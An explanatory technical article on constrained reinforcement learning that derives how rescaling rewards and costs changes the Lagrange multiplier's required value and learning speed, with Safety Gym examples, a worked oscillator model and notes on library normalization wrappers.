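# Reward and cost scaling in constrained reinforcement learning

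## Constrained reinforcement learning and its two signals

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a fixed limit. It suits tasks where one number measures success and another measures harm, such as a robot that should reach its destinations quickly but rarely drive through dangerous areas. The most common algorithms multiply the cost by a learned factor and subtract the result from the reward. The units of both reward and cost are arbitrary, since nothing in the task determines whether reaching a goal is worth 1 point or 100. The choice of units affects training substantially, even though it doesn't change which behavior is best.

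In reinforcement learning, an agent acts over a series of time steps. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the task's designer defines. The policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network with parameters θ. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected return.

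A standard example with costs is the Goal task in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks for comparing agents that learn under constraints. A small robot called Point, which can turn and drive forward or back, heads for a marked circle on a flat floor. It earns a reward for entering the circle and a smaller bonus for progress towards it. Once it enters, a new goal appears elsewhere, and the episode continues to its 1,000th step. The floor also has hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through, and the direct route often crosses them. Each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced the suite, sets the limit at 25 per episode, which allows the robot to spend an average of 2.5% of its time in hazards. The limit applies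 to the expected total, so a policy that spends 50 steps in hazards in half of its episodes, and none in the other half, meets it exactly.

The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions with their limits. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) for its expected cost and d for the cost limit. The problem is then to

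maximize J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if it meets the limit. For the robot, J_C is the expected number of hazard steps in an episode and d is 25. Ray and colleagues use plain sums over the episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, defines the CMDP with discounted sums, which multiply a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

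Instead of setting a limit, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, such as half a point per hazard step. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce 25 hazard steps per episode. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't account for harm during training, even if the final policy is safe.

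### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but let the algorithm find its size. They work with the function

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the multiplier and J_C − d is the constraint violation, positive when the policy is over the limit. Take a policy with an expected return of 20 and an expected cost of 60. At λ = 0.5 its score is 20 − 0.5 × 35 = 2.5.

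For a fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost. The maximum is never below the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0 and the penalty term can only add to its score. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the return that a feasible policy can reach, and the tightest bound comes from minimizing over λ:

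minimize over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of L(π, λ).

In many non-convex problems, even the tightest bound stays above the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. A CMDP is not convex in the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. But Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that its duality gap is zero if some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, which is called Slater's condition. A robot that starts outside the hazards can meet this condition by standing still. A neural network can represent only some of the possible policies, so in deep reinforcement learning the result holds approximately at best.

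The algorithm alternates between two steps:

- Policy update: θ ← θ + ε ∇_θ [J_R(π_θ) − λ J_C(π_θ)]
- Multiplier update: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π_θ) − d))

Here ε is the policy's learning rate and η is the dual step size, the learning rate of the multiplier λ. Because the limit d does not depend on θ, it drops out of the policy update and affects the policy only through λ. With η = 0.01, a batch of episodes that averages 60 hazard steps raises λ by 0.35, and a batch that averages 15 lowers it by 0.10. The floor at zero on λ prevents the algorithm from rewarding the robot for entering hazards.

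The multiplier is updated only a few hundred times in a typical run. Ray and colleagues trained Point robots for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or 30 episodes, so updating the multiplier once per batch gives about 333 updates. Users can't just make each update large, because convergence proofs require the policy to learn on a faster timescale than the multiplier, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. But when the multiplier changes slowly, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They also saw costs overshoot or oscillate in a majority of Safety Gym environments. The oscillation comes from the update rule, which adds up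 past violations. λ therefore keeps rising until the cost has come back down to the limit, by which time λ is often too high and the cost falls well below the limit.

*Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, a software library of these algorithms, warns users about the same choice. If the initial λ or its learning rate is large, the agent may earn little reward; otherwise, it may break the constraint.

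### The multiplier as an exchange rate

At the optimum the multiplier has a definite meaning. Let P(d) be the best expected return under the limit d, and let λ⋆ be the multiplier that gives the tightest bound. Now change the limit to d′. The best policy π′ for the new limit has J_C(π′) ≤ d′, so its Lagrangian score under the old limit is at least P(d′) − λ⋆(d′ − d). With a zero duality gap, no policy can score more than P(d) at λ⋆. Hence

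P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ⋆(d′ − d) for every d′.

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ⋆. It touches the curve P at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, so if the curve is smooth at d, λ⋆ is its slope there. Allowing one more hazard step per episode increases the reward by about λ⋆. If the limit is so loose that the robot would not use a larger allowance, λ⋆ is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". Its units here are points of reward per hazard step, so a λ of 2 in one task is not comparable to a λ of 2 in another that scores reward differently.

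Spoor and colleagues measured the curve on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained agents with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and recorded the return and cost. On the Point robot's Goal task, the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 10 gave a return of 5.80 at a cost of 8.49, and the one chosen for a limit of 25 gave a return of 23.80 at a cost of 25.48. The second policy's return was 18.00 points higher with 16.99 more hazard steps, or about 1.06 points per step. Runs that learned the multiplier by the update above had returns of 6.62 and 22.83 at costs of 9.06 and 25.52, which is almost the same rate, 0.98 points per step.

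These figures are rough. At the tight limit, the cost under the fixed multiplier varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 4.84, more than half its mean. The figures are also averages over an interval. Paternain and colleagues' proof relies on P being concave, so each further unit of allowed cost adds no more reward than the one before. The exchange rate should therefore be somewhat below the average at a limit of 25 and somewhat above it near 8.5. Still, about one point per hazard step is a usable figure for this task.

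Raising the cost limit does not always increase the return measurably. On a task where the Point robot earns reward by driving around a circle, runs with a learned multiplier returned 42.43 under a limit of 10 and 41.80 under a limit of 25.

Researchers differ somewhat on how hard λ⋆ is to find. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* treats finding it as relatively simple, and as the only task that a constrained problem adds to ordinary reinforcement learning. Spoor and colleagues quote a remark by Paternain and colleagues that it "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". The second view seems closer to what happens in practice, where results depend heavily on the starting value and on η.

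### Advantages and critics

The policy update uses the gradients of J_R and J_C, which the algorithm estimates from experience using advantages. The reward advantage A_R estimates how much more return an action will bring than the policy's average in that state. The cost advantage A_C is the same comparison for cost, so a positive value means the action is more costly than average. The baselines come from two further networks, a reward critic that predicts future reward from a given state and a cost critic that predicts future cost.

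The gradient of J_R is then proportional to the average, over the steps in a batch, of

A_R × ∇_θ log π_θ(action | state),

and the gradient of J_C has the same form with A_C. Following the first gradient makes actions with positive reward advantages more probable. Because both expressions share the factor ∇_θ log π_θ, the policy update can use a single combined advantage,

A = A_R − λA_C.

Suppose the robot faces a hazard with the goal behind it. Driving straight would bring 1 more point and 6 more hazard steps than its average behavior. At λ = 0.1, the combined advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the update makes driving straight more likely. At λ = 0.5, it is 1 − 3 = −2, so the update makes driving straight less likely.

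Some earlier algorithms used a single critic for the combined signal. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. A combined critic would have to relearn its predictions each time λ changed, whereas the separate critics predict quantities that do not involve λ.

Most of the algorithms below build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience. PPO clips its objective to remove the incentive to move action probabilities far from those that produced the batch. The usual optimizer is Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so step length depends little on the gradient's overall scale.

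In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested several methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a learned multiplier. Averaged over 18 environments, it ended training with 2.6% of ordinary PPO's constraint violation and 24% of ordinary PPO's return. On the four-legged Doggo robot, the hardest to control, its return was zero. The basic scheme has lasted despite these low returns. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on making constrained training more stable, describes the same alternation between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. It lists PPO-Lag alongside SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, which apply the same scheme to algorithms that learn from stored experience.

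### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Multiply every reward by a positive constant ρ, the reward scale, and multiply every cost and the cost limit by another positive constant a, the cost scale. The feasible policies and the best policy among them stay the same. The proof takes two lines:

1. aJ_C(π) ≤ ad exactly when J_C(π) ≤ d, so the same policies are feasible.
2. ρJ_R(π) ≥ ρJ_R(π′) exactly when J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π′), so the same feasible policy comes out on top.

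Multiplying every reward by ten, counting each hazard step as 0.04 instead of 1, and lowering the limit from 25 to 1 would not change the robot's best route across the floor. The limit has to scale by the same factor as the costs. Counting each hazard step as 2 and leaving the limit at 25 would define a stricter problem, with an allowance of 12.5 steps.

The learning algorithm, however, behaves differently after rescaling. The exchange rate λ⋆ depends on the units of reward and cost, so it becomes ρ/a times as large. For the robot, a rate of 1 point per hazard step becomes 10/0.04 = 250. An algorithm that starts from λ = 0 with an unchanged η must now reach 250. The effective dual step size, which measures how fast the real penalty responds to a violation, also changes. Stooke and colleagues trained Point on the Goal task with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size. The three problems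 have the same optimal policy, but their learning curves differed dramatically without a correction for scale.

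## How rescaling changes the penalty and the multiplier's speed

Suppose a designer multiplies all rewards by ρ, multiplies all costs and the limit by a, and leaves every setting of the algorithm alone. The Lagrangian becomes

ρJ_R − λ(aJ_C − ad) = ρ[J_R − (λa/ρ)(J_C − d)].

The brackets contain the original Lagrangian, with λa/ρ where the multiplier used to be. This number is the raw-unit penalty weight,

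w = λa/ρ,

the weight that the policy update puts on cost relative to reward when both are in their original units. Two runs with different values of λ push the policy in the same direction if their values of w agree. The original problem has its solution at w = λ⋆, so the rescaled multiplier has to reach ρλ⋆/a.

The factor ρ outside the brackets scales every policy gradient without changing its direction. Under plain gradient ascent, the designer would divide the policy's learning rate ε by ρ to compensate. Adam makes most of that correction automatically. Some implementations add another factor, as in OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, where the surrogate objective divides A_R − λA_C by 1 + λ. This leaves w unchanged but makes the step size depend on λ. The derivation assumes that advantages enter the policy update at their measured size, which is not true if an implementation standardizes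 them.

The multiplier update works with the rescaled violation:

λ ← λ + η(aJ_C − ad) = λ + ηa(J_C − d).

Multiplying both sides by a/ρ turns this into an update for w:

w ← w + η(a²/ρ)(J_C − d).

The floor at zero still applies after rescaling because a/ρ is positive, so the effective dual step size is ηa²/ρ. Making rewards ten times as large therefore makes the penalty respond ten times more slowly to the same violation, while making costs ten times as large makes it respond a hundred times faster.

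### Why the cost scale is squared

The cost scale affects both the violation the algorithm measures and the penalty it applies. If each hazard step counts as 10 instead of 1, an excess of 35 steps is measured as 350, and λ rises ten times as much. Each unit of λ then subtracts ten times as much from the objective for every hazard step. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) notes that larger cost values make λ grow faster, but the second effect is just as large. Reward appears only in the policy update, so multiplying it by ten makes the penalty ten times smaller relative to the reward.

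The choice of cost unit can greatly change how quickly the penalty responds. One programmer might count hazard steps in a 1,000-step episode and set the limit at 25. Another might give each hazard step a cost of 0.001, so that the total is the fraction of the episode spent in hazards, and set the limit at 0.025. The constraint is the same, but a is 1/1,000, and with the same η the second programmer's penalty responds a million times more slowly.

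### Conversions that keep learning the same

To reproduce the original run in the new units, w has to start at the same value and move at the same speed. Two conversions achieve this:

- initial multiplier: replace λ₀ by λ₀ρ/a
- dual step size: replace η by ηρ/a²

Any upper bound on the multiplier must be rescaled by the same factor as its initial value. Otherwise, a bound of 100 that had no effect before would prevent λ from reaching a new optimum of 250. Stooke and colleagues' rule for rescaling rewards scales the initial multiplier and all of their controller's gains by ρ. Their controller combines the usual running sum with terms for the current violation and its recent rise. Each term is a gain times a cost quantity, and the result multiplies a cost, so a change of cost scale also requires multiplying every gain by 1/a².

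The Point robot from the previous section can be used to check this conversion. In original units, with η = 0.01, a batch averaging 60 hazard steps against a limit of 25 raised λ by 0.35. Suppose rewards are now multiplied by 10 and costs by 0.04, which makes the limit 1. The converted step size is 0.01 × 10/0.0016 = 62.5. The same batch has a measured cost of 2.4 and a violation of 1.4, so λ rises by 87.5, and w rises by 87.5 × 0.04/10 = 0.35, as before. With η left at 0.01, w would rise by only 0.000056. It would then need almost 18,000 updates to reach its required value of about 1, while a typical run has about 333.

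Forgetting to rescale the limit is a different kind of mistake, because no step size can repair it. If costs are a times as large and the limit stays at d, the update becomes

w ← w + η(a²/ρ)(J_C − d/a),

and the algorithm enforces a limit of d/a. With hazard steps counted as 0.04 and a limit still at 25, the robot may spend 625 of its 1,000 steps in hazards. It would probably never exceed that, so λ would stay at zero and the training would amount to ordinary PPO. With hazard steps counted as 10, the allowance shrinks to 2.5 steps. Neither error is obvious from a training log. The logged cost sits at or below the logged limit, as it should, and only a count of actual hazard steps would reveal the problem.

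### A worked example

A problem with a single number x in place of a policy shows what the change in speed does. Let

J_R = −(x − 2)²/2, J_C = x, d = 1.

Without the constraint, the best choice is x = 2. With it, the best choice is x = 1, and the weight that makes x = 1 optimal is w = 1, since the reward's slope there is 1. Hold the policy step fixed in original reward units, and choose the unit of time so that x approaches its current optimum, 2 − w, with a time constant of 1. In continuous time the two updates are then

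dx/dt = 2 − x − w and dw/dt = κ(x − 1), with κ = ηa²/ρ,

where η is now the multiplier's rate per unit of time. Let u = x − 1 be the violation. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives u″ + u′ + κu = 0. Solutions of the form e^(st) require

s² + s + κ = 0, so s = (−1 ± √(1 − 4κ))/2.

When κ is at most 1/4, both roots are real and the violation decays smoothly. When κ is above 1/4, the roots are complex, and x and w oscillate.

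With κ = 0.1 in the original units, the roots are −0.113 and −0.887. The slower root, −0.113, determines how quickly x converges, with a time constant of about 9. Starting from λ = 0 and x = 2, x comes within 0.1 of the limit after about 22 time units and never drops below it.

Multiplying the costs and the limit by 10 raises κ to 10. The roots become −0.5 ± 3.12i, so x and w oscillate with a period of about 2. By time 0.55, w reaches 3.4, more than three times its correct value. x keeps falling to 0.4, where the return is −1.29 instead of the −0.5 available at the limit. Then w drops back to its floor of zero, and x climbs to 1.25, over the limit again. Each later peak is 37% as high as the one before. Making the costs just 1.6 times as large pushes κ past 1/4, which is enough to cause some oscillation.

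Multiplying the original costs and limit by 0.1 has the opposite effect. κ drops to 0.001, and the slow root gives a time constant of about 1,000. After 100 time units, x is still at 1.91. It takes about 2,300 time units to come within 0.1 of the limit, a hundred times longer than with the original scaling. If training stopped before then, someone looking at the result might conclude that the constraint had been ignored.

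The example is a small case of an older result. Platt and Barr, whose 1988 analysis Stooke and colleagues review, studied the minimization of a function f under a constraint g = 0, with parameters x and a multiplier that moves at rate α times g. They found that the parameters obey

x″ + Ax′ + αg∇g = 0,

the equation of a damped oscillator, where the damping A is the curvature of f plus λ times the curvature of g. The last term contains both g and its gradient, so multiplying the constraint by a multiplies the term by a². It is the same square as before.

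In real training, too large an effective step can destabilize the multiplier and lower returns even when cost is tightly controlled. On DoggoGoal2, a crowded Goal task for the four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate over several orders of magnitude. The cost oscillations became faster, as the example predicts, but they also became smaller and eventually disappeared, while returns fell. The equations account for part of this. Without damping, κu² + (w − 1)² stays constant over a cycle, so for a given swing in w, the swing in cost shrinks as 1/√κ. A fast multiplier controls cost tightly but makes the penalty swing sharply. In a closer comparison on DoggoButton1, another Doggo task, the largest learning rate made the multiplier swing between its extremes, and Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower returns to those swings.

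### Other ways to update the multiplier

The a²/ρ rule applies to a plain gradient step on λ, but many programs update λ differently. OmniSafe defines the loss as −λ(mean episode cost − limit) and minimizes it with whichever PyTorch optimizer the user names. Its documentation gives the plain gradient step, which is only one of the available choices. In the derivations below, g = J_C − d is the violation in original units, so the algorithm measures ag.

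When Adam updates λ, each step is η times the ratio of the gradient's running mean to its typical size. The gradient is proportional to ag, so a cancels from the ratio, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid division by zero. While the violation keeps its sign and roughly its size, the ratio is about 1, so λ moves by about η per update and w by about ηa/ρ. The cost scale therefore affects the penalty but not the speed of λ. Once the violation changes sign, the steps depend on how recent violations compare with past ones, but a still cancels.

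The documentation of SafePO, another library of constrained algorithms, gives a learning rate of 0.035 for Adam and an initial multiplier of 0.001. At that rate, λ can rise by at most about 11.7 over 333 updates. That is more than enough for the Point robot in its original units, where λ⋆ is about 1. With the rescaled rewards and costs, λ⋆ is 250, and λ would need about 7,100 updates to reach it.

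The cancellation applies to anything that changes only the size of the measured violation. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a second cost signal to the violation, from a model that interprets images and text, and updates the multiplier with Adam. Under Adam, the weight on this signal can have an effect only if it alters the sign of the violation or the relative sizes of successive violations. A sweep over the weight on the FormulaOne-L2 task tested whether it could be mistaken for a change in learning rate. In the three comparable settings with the signal on, the signal never altered the violation's sign, and larger weights did not clearly lower cost.

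Some methods store ln λ instead of λ, which keeps the multiplier positive without a floor. The simplest version uses the update ln λ ← ln λ + ηag, where ag is the measured violation. Because w is λ times a constant, ln w changes by the same amount, so w changes by about ηa·w·g when steps are small. This speed is proportional to the cost scale a and doesn't depend on the reward scale.

The true gradient gives a different rule. The Lagrangian's penalty term is λag, and by the chain rule its derivative with respect to ln λ is also λag, so ln λ moves by ηλag. Substituting λa = ρw turns this into ηρwg, and w changes by about ηρ·w²·g. At a given w, this change doesn't depend on the cost scale, and the reward scale is now in the numerator. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models with one learned score for helpfulness and another for harm, uses this rule, with the constraint written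 so that its limit is zero. At the same w, multiplying rewards by ten makes this multiplier ten times faster, but makes a plain one ten times slower. If λ₀ stays fixed when rewards grow tenfold, however, w starts at a tenth of its old value. The w² factor is then a hundred times smaller while ρ is ten times larger, so the first steps are ten times slower.

Applying Adam to ln λ removes the effect of both scales. The constant factors cancel whichever of the two gradients Adam receives. While the violation keeps its sign, each update moves ln λ by about η, so w grows or shrinks by a fraction of about η. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this rule in its SAC-Lagrangian baseline.

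| Multiplier update | Change in w per update | Step size that keeps the speed the same | Costs × 10 | Rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient on λ | η(a²/ρ)·g | ηρ/a² | 100 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Adam on λ | about ±ηa/ρ | ηρ/a | 10 times faster | 10 times slower |
| ln λ moved by the violation | about ηa·w·g | η/a | 10 times faster | no change |
| ln λ moved by its true gradient | about ηρ·w²·g | η/ρ | no change | 10 times faster |
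| Adam on ln λ | about ±η·w | η | no change | no change |

The last two columns compare speeds at the same w, with the limit and costs rescaled together. In every row, the initial multiplier must still be scaled by ρ/a, which can matter a lot even for Adam on ln λ. On running tasks, the SAC-Lagrangian baseline starts λ at 0.001 and updates it once per episode with a learning rate of 0.0001. If costs became ten times smaller and λ₀ stayed the same, λ would have to grow by an extra factor of 10, which takes ln 10/0.0001, or about 23,000 episodes.

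### How much the required multiplier varies

If tasks differed only in their reward and cost units, a designer could use the formula ρλ⋆/a to convert a good multiplier from one task to another. Two sets of experiments show how much good multipliers vary between tasks for reasons other than units.

Spoor and colleagues trained the fixed-multiplier agents described in the previous section with ten random seeds per setting and plotted their return against cost. For each of the eight tasks, the plot gives an empirical Pareto frontier, the curve of the best trade-offs the agents found. In four tasks, the Point robot navigates around hazards or boundaries. In the other four, the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward and incur cost when they exceed a speed limit. For two cost limits per task, Spoor and colleagues read off the fixed multiplier at which the smoothed cost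 curve crosses the limit.

| Task | Cost limits | Multiplier at the tighter limit | Multiplier at the looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 4.67 | 2.31 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 7.95 | 4.33 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 2.24 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
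| Ant | 25 and 400 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

The values range from 0.07 to 7.95, a factor of more than 100. The lowest is uncertain because it is below 0.1, the smallest multiplier that Spoor and colleagues used in training. At a cost limit of 25, the only limit that all eight tasks share, the values range from 0.73 to 4.33, a factor of about 6.

Constant reward and cost scales explain none of this, because in all of these runs Spoor and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. If rewards grow by a factor of ρ and costs by a factor of a, that ratio grows by ρ/a, so the balance between the reward and cost terms at a given λ stays the same. Because of this rescaling, the 2.31 for the Goal task doesn't mean 2.31 points of reward per hazard step. The actual exchange rate, estimated in the previous section from the policies' returns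 and costs, was about 1 point per step.

Scale does affect the frontiers themselves, which are in original units. On Walker2d, where returns run into the thousands, the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 gave a return of 2,669 at a cost of 3, and the one chosen for a limit of 400 gave 4,334 at a cost of 410. Between the two, return rises by about 4 points per unit of cost, four times the rate on the Goal task. Spoor and colleagues find that the running tasks generally have steeper frontiers and attribute this to the different scales of return and cost. A designer without gradient balancing would have to account for this difference as well as the one in the table.

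Changes within a single task can't come from units, because the units are the same at both limits. In all eight tasks, the tighter limit requires a larger multiplier. The multiplier increases by about a third on Circle, by roughly a factor of 2 on five other tasks and by a factor of 3 on Push. Hopper's factor of 16 depends on the doubtful 0.07. A multiplier that rises as the limit tightens fits the concave curve P(d) from the previous section. Hopper's frontier is not concave throughout, since it flattens above a cost of about 25 and steepens again above about 300.

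These multipliers are also imprecise. On Circle, the agents trained at the supposedly correct value of 0.80 ended with an average cost of 4.75, far below the limit of 25. Differences of a few tenths between tasks therefore mean little, but a sixfold range is hard to explain as noise.

The second set comes from *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Transformer on records of an agent searching for and then exploiting a hidden task. On a new task, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts by reading its own history of actions, rewards and costs. The method then makes costly actions less likely by multiplying each action's probability by e^(−λĉ), where λ is the multiplier and ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost. Kwon and colleagues tried fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. For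 each environment, they recorded the largest value up to which the final return stayed above 75% of the return at λ = 0.

The largest usable multiplier was 1 in DarkRoom (a grid world with a hidden goal), 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. The tested values were about a factor of 3 apart, so the true ratio between the largest and smallest of these limits could be between about 10 and about 100. Each is an upper limit on the penalty, not the multiplier needed to meet a particular budget.

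Differences in units can't explain the variation in λ. The predicted cost is already divided by the standard deviation of cost in the environment's training data, so multiplying all costs by a constant changes nothing. Reward doesn't appear in the formula, because λ weighs cost against the probabilities of the trained policy. A likelier source of the variation is how concentrated that policy is on its usual actions. For continuous actions the policy is a bell curve, and where predicted cost is nearly linear in the action, the penalty shifts the curve's center by the product of λ, the slope of the predicted cost, and the curve's variance. A policy with a tenth of the variance therefore needs ten times the multiplier for the same shift. Kwon and colleagues did not test how much of the range in λ comes from differences in policy variance.

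However, they built the conversion rules into their multiplier update. The update divides the violation by the largest budget in the environment's range and uses a step size equal to the largest usable value of λ. An episode whose cost exceeds its budget by that largest budget therefore raises λ from zero to its maximum. With this scaling, the step-size rule they had chosen in DarkRoom worked in all five environments, but they still had to run a separate sweep in each one to set the maximum λ.

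*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a single fixed penalty factor of 5 on six tasks, from robot control to driving, all of which counted cost as 0 or 1 per step. The method uses an exact penalty, which penalizes only the part of the predicted cost above the limit. The factor must be at least as large as the largest multiplier required, but making it larger than that does not change the ideal solution. The success of one value across six tasks therefore suggests that 5 was usually large enough. It is only weak evidence that the tasks required similar multipliers, especially since a second stage corrected unsafe actions afterwards.

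### Whether an adaptive multiplier makes scale irrelevant

A learned multiplier is supposed to adjust to the choice of units so that the designer doesn't have to. If rescaling changes λ⋆ from 1 to 250, the update keeps raising λ for as long as the constraint is violated.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, support this objection with an experiment outside reinforcement learning. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points in the plane, half from each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values (zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100) first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as dual step sizes for a learned multiplier. None of the fixed penalties gave 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75%. The learned multiplier gave 70% for 15 of the 20 step sizes, and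 λ settled near 1.83 each time. Ramirez and colleagues say that a poor penalty coefficient changes which problem is solved, while a poor step size only affects how well the intended problem is solved.

The argument is correct about the multiplier's final value if the updates converge. In another example by Ramirez and colleagues, the Lagrangian curves the wrong way for every multiplier, so plain updates never converge and the method needs extra damping. The larger difficulty, though, is how long convergence takes and what happens in the meantime.

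Of the five failures in the classification experiment, one had a step size of zero, so the multiplier could not move. In the other four, the multiplier moved too slowly for the 10,000 training iterations. With a step size of 0.001, λ ended at 1.63 and the average probability was 60%. With a step size of 0.0001, λ ended at 0.20. The violation never exceeded about 0.2, so each iteration could add at most about 0.00002 to λ, and reaching 1.83 would have taken more than 90,000 iterations.

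The range of successful step sizes also looks narrower in cost units. It runs from 0.00215 to 100, a factor of about 46,500. Under a plain gradient update, rescaling costs by some factor has the same effect as rescaling the step size by the square of that factor, so rescaling costs by about 216 crosses the whole range. Switching from hazard steps per episode to the fraction of the episode spent in hazards is a larger change, a factor of 1,000. The largest workable step size may also be smaller in reinforcement learning. Ramirez and colleagues computed the violation exactly from all 400 points at every iteration, whereas an agent estimates it from a few noisy episodes, and a large step size passes that noise into the penalty.

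For a plain update, there is even a simple formula for the price of a slow multiplier. Only violations can raise w. If w starts at zero, ends at λ⋆ and doesn't touch the floor in between, the violations over all updates must add up to

λ⋆ ÷ (ηa²/ρ),

counting batches below the limit as negative. For the Point robot with λ⋆ = 1 and η = 0.01, the sum is 100. With 30 episodes per batch, that is 3,000 hazard steps beyond the allowance. If costs and limit shrink to a tenth and η stays the same, the sum becomes 10,000, or 300,000 hazard steps. Even if the robot kept exceeding its limit by 35 steps per episode, w would need 286 of the 333 updates to reach the right value. A better policy optimizer cannot reduce this total, because a policy that violates the limit less also raises the penalty more slowly.

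Reports from full-scale training also indicate that the transient matters. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a policy update that helps restore feasibility, varied the initial multiplier and its learning rate on navigation and running tasks. PPO-Lag often became overly cautious when the initial multiplier was large, and could violate the constraint for long stretches when it was small. Changing the units without converting λ₀ and η would alter the starting penalty and its speed in the same way. *CSPO* and the paper on adaptive shielding both present Lagrangian baselines as fragile in order to recommend something else, so their accounts may be somewhat unfavorable, but the effect is in the direction the derivation predicts.

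Adaptation works well when the multiplier has to move only a moderate distance. Spoor and colleagues used an initial multiplier of 1 and a dual step size of 0.035 for all eight of their tasks, with the gradients balanced as described above. On the four running tasks with a limit of 25, the learned multipliers brought the average cost to between 22 and 28 over about 1,750 updates. The fixed multipliers for these tasks were between 1.11 and 1.70, all close to the starting value.

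## Normalizing rewards and costs before learning

The previous section treated ρ and a as constants that a designer chooses once. Many libraries can compute them from data by measuring how much the rewards or costs vary, then divide by that amount. They usually do this in a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that alters each reward or cost before the learning algorithm receives it. The formula w = λa/ρ still holds throughout training, but ρ and a now change along with the policy.

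### Wrappers at the environment's output

The simplest wrapper multiplies by a fixed number. Gymnasium, the standard Python interface to reinforcement learning environments, has a wrapper called TransformReward that applies a user-chosen function to each reward (documented in *Reward Wrappers*). If the function multiplies by 0.1, ρ is 0.1 for the whole run, and the conversions from the previous section apply exactly.

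A second wrapper in Gymnasium, NormalizeReward, works out its own divisor. At each step it updates a discounted sum of the rewards so far,

G_t = γG_(t−1) + r_t, with γ = 0.99 by default,

adds the new G_t to a running estimate of the variance of G, and passes on

r_t / √(Var(G) + 10⁻⁸).

The sum runs over past rewards because future ones aren't available yet, and its spread should be similar to that of the returns the critic predicts. If rewards on successive steps were independent with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of G would be s/√(1 − γ²), or about 7.1s for γ = 0.99. The wrapper doesn't subtract a mean or clip anything, so zero rewards stay zero and positive rewards stay positive. At any given moment, it applies a reward scale of ρ = 1/√Var(G).

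That scale can change quickly at the start. In an example from Gymnasium's documentation, random actions drive a small car for 100 steps, once with the wrapper and once without it, using the same random seeds. The wrapper multiplied the mean reward by 4.8 and the standard deviation by 9.6. A constant factor would have multiplied both equally, so ρ must have varied considerably within those 100 steps. MASA, a library for safe reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of divisor but clips the result to between −10 and 10.

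OmniSafe (2023) has one wrapper for rewards and another for costs, and both standardize single steps instead of discounted sums. The source code of the underlying Normalizer class in OmniSafe gives the exact formula. A value x becomes

(x − m) / max(s, 0.01), clipped to between −5 and 5,

where m is the running mean and s the running sample standard deviation. The class adds x to these statistics before using them, and it gives every step since the start of training equal weight. With a single environment, the very first value passes through unchanged. The cost wrapper also keeps the original cost, which OmniSafe uses for its multiplier update, so normalization affects only the critics and the policy update. The code in OmniSafe that attaches the wrappers puts them on the training environment but not on the evaluation environment, where rewards and costs stay in original units.

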